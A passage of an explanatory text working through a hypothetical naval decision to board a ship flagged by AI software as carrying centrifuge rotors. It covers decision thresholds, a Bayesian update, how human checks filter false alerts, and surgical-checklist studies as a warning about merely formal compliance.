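The defence minister has decided, before seeing any probability, that missing a real shipment would be four times as bad as boarding an innocent ship. That makes the threshold for boarding 0.2. At 10 a.m. the estimate is 0.3, which exceeds the threshold, but the rules require the minister to wait twelve hours after the alert before ordering a boarding if the ship will stay within reach.

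The photographs arrive at 3 p.m. and show none of the crates that centrifuge rotors need. Suppose such photographs would miss the crates in 20 per cent of real shipments, and would show nothing suspicious for 80 per cent of innocent ships. The probability falls to:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.10

The wait and the photographs together have changed a Go to a No-Go. At 6 p.m. the minister signs an order to follow the ship and request an inspection in port.

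Other false alerts would get through. Imagine 100 of them, with these causes and results:

| Cause of the false alert | Alerts | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI misread a genuine document | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| An official record was out of date | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| A rival forged the evidence | 20 | 2 | 18 |

The procedure stops 71 of the 100 false alerts, but forgeries make up nearly two-thirds of the 29 that remain, up from a fifth of the original 100. A second analyst is good at catching a machine's misreading of a page but much worse at recognizing that the page itself is forged. A rival who knew the procedure could forge the photographs too.

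With a probability of 0.10, the ship might still have carried the rotors, and it could transfer them to another vessel before reaching port. Every check starts with an alert, so smugglers that the software never flags would escape them all. The commander could avoid the wait by claiming that the ship was about to change course. No step tests whether the minister was right to treat a missed shipment as four times as bad as a mistaken boarding. If the minister had treated it as 20 times as bad, the threshold would have been about 0.05, and the same photographs would have led to an order to board.

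The effect of these steps would depend largely on whether people took them seriously. A 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world reported that the death rate among surgical patients fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after the hospitals introduced a safety checklist. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted such checklists, the rate fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could have been chance. The reasons are disputed, but some teams may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. A naval staff could likewise treat the second analyst and the option without force as formalities, and its log would look just as complete.
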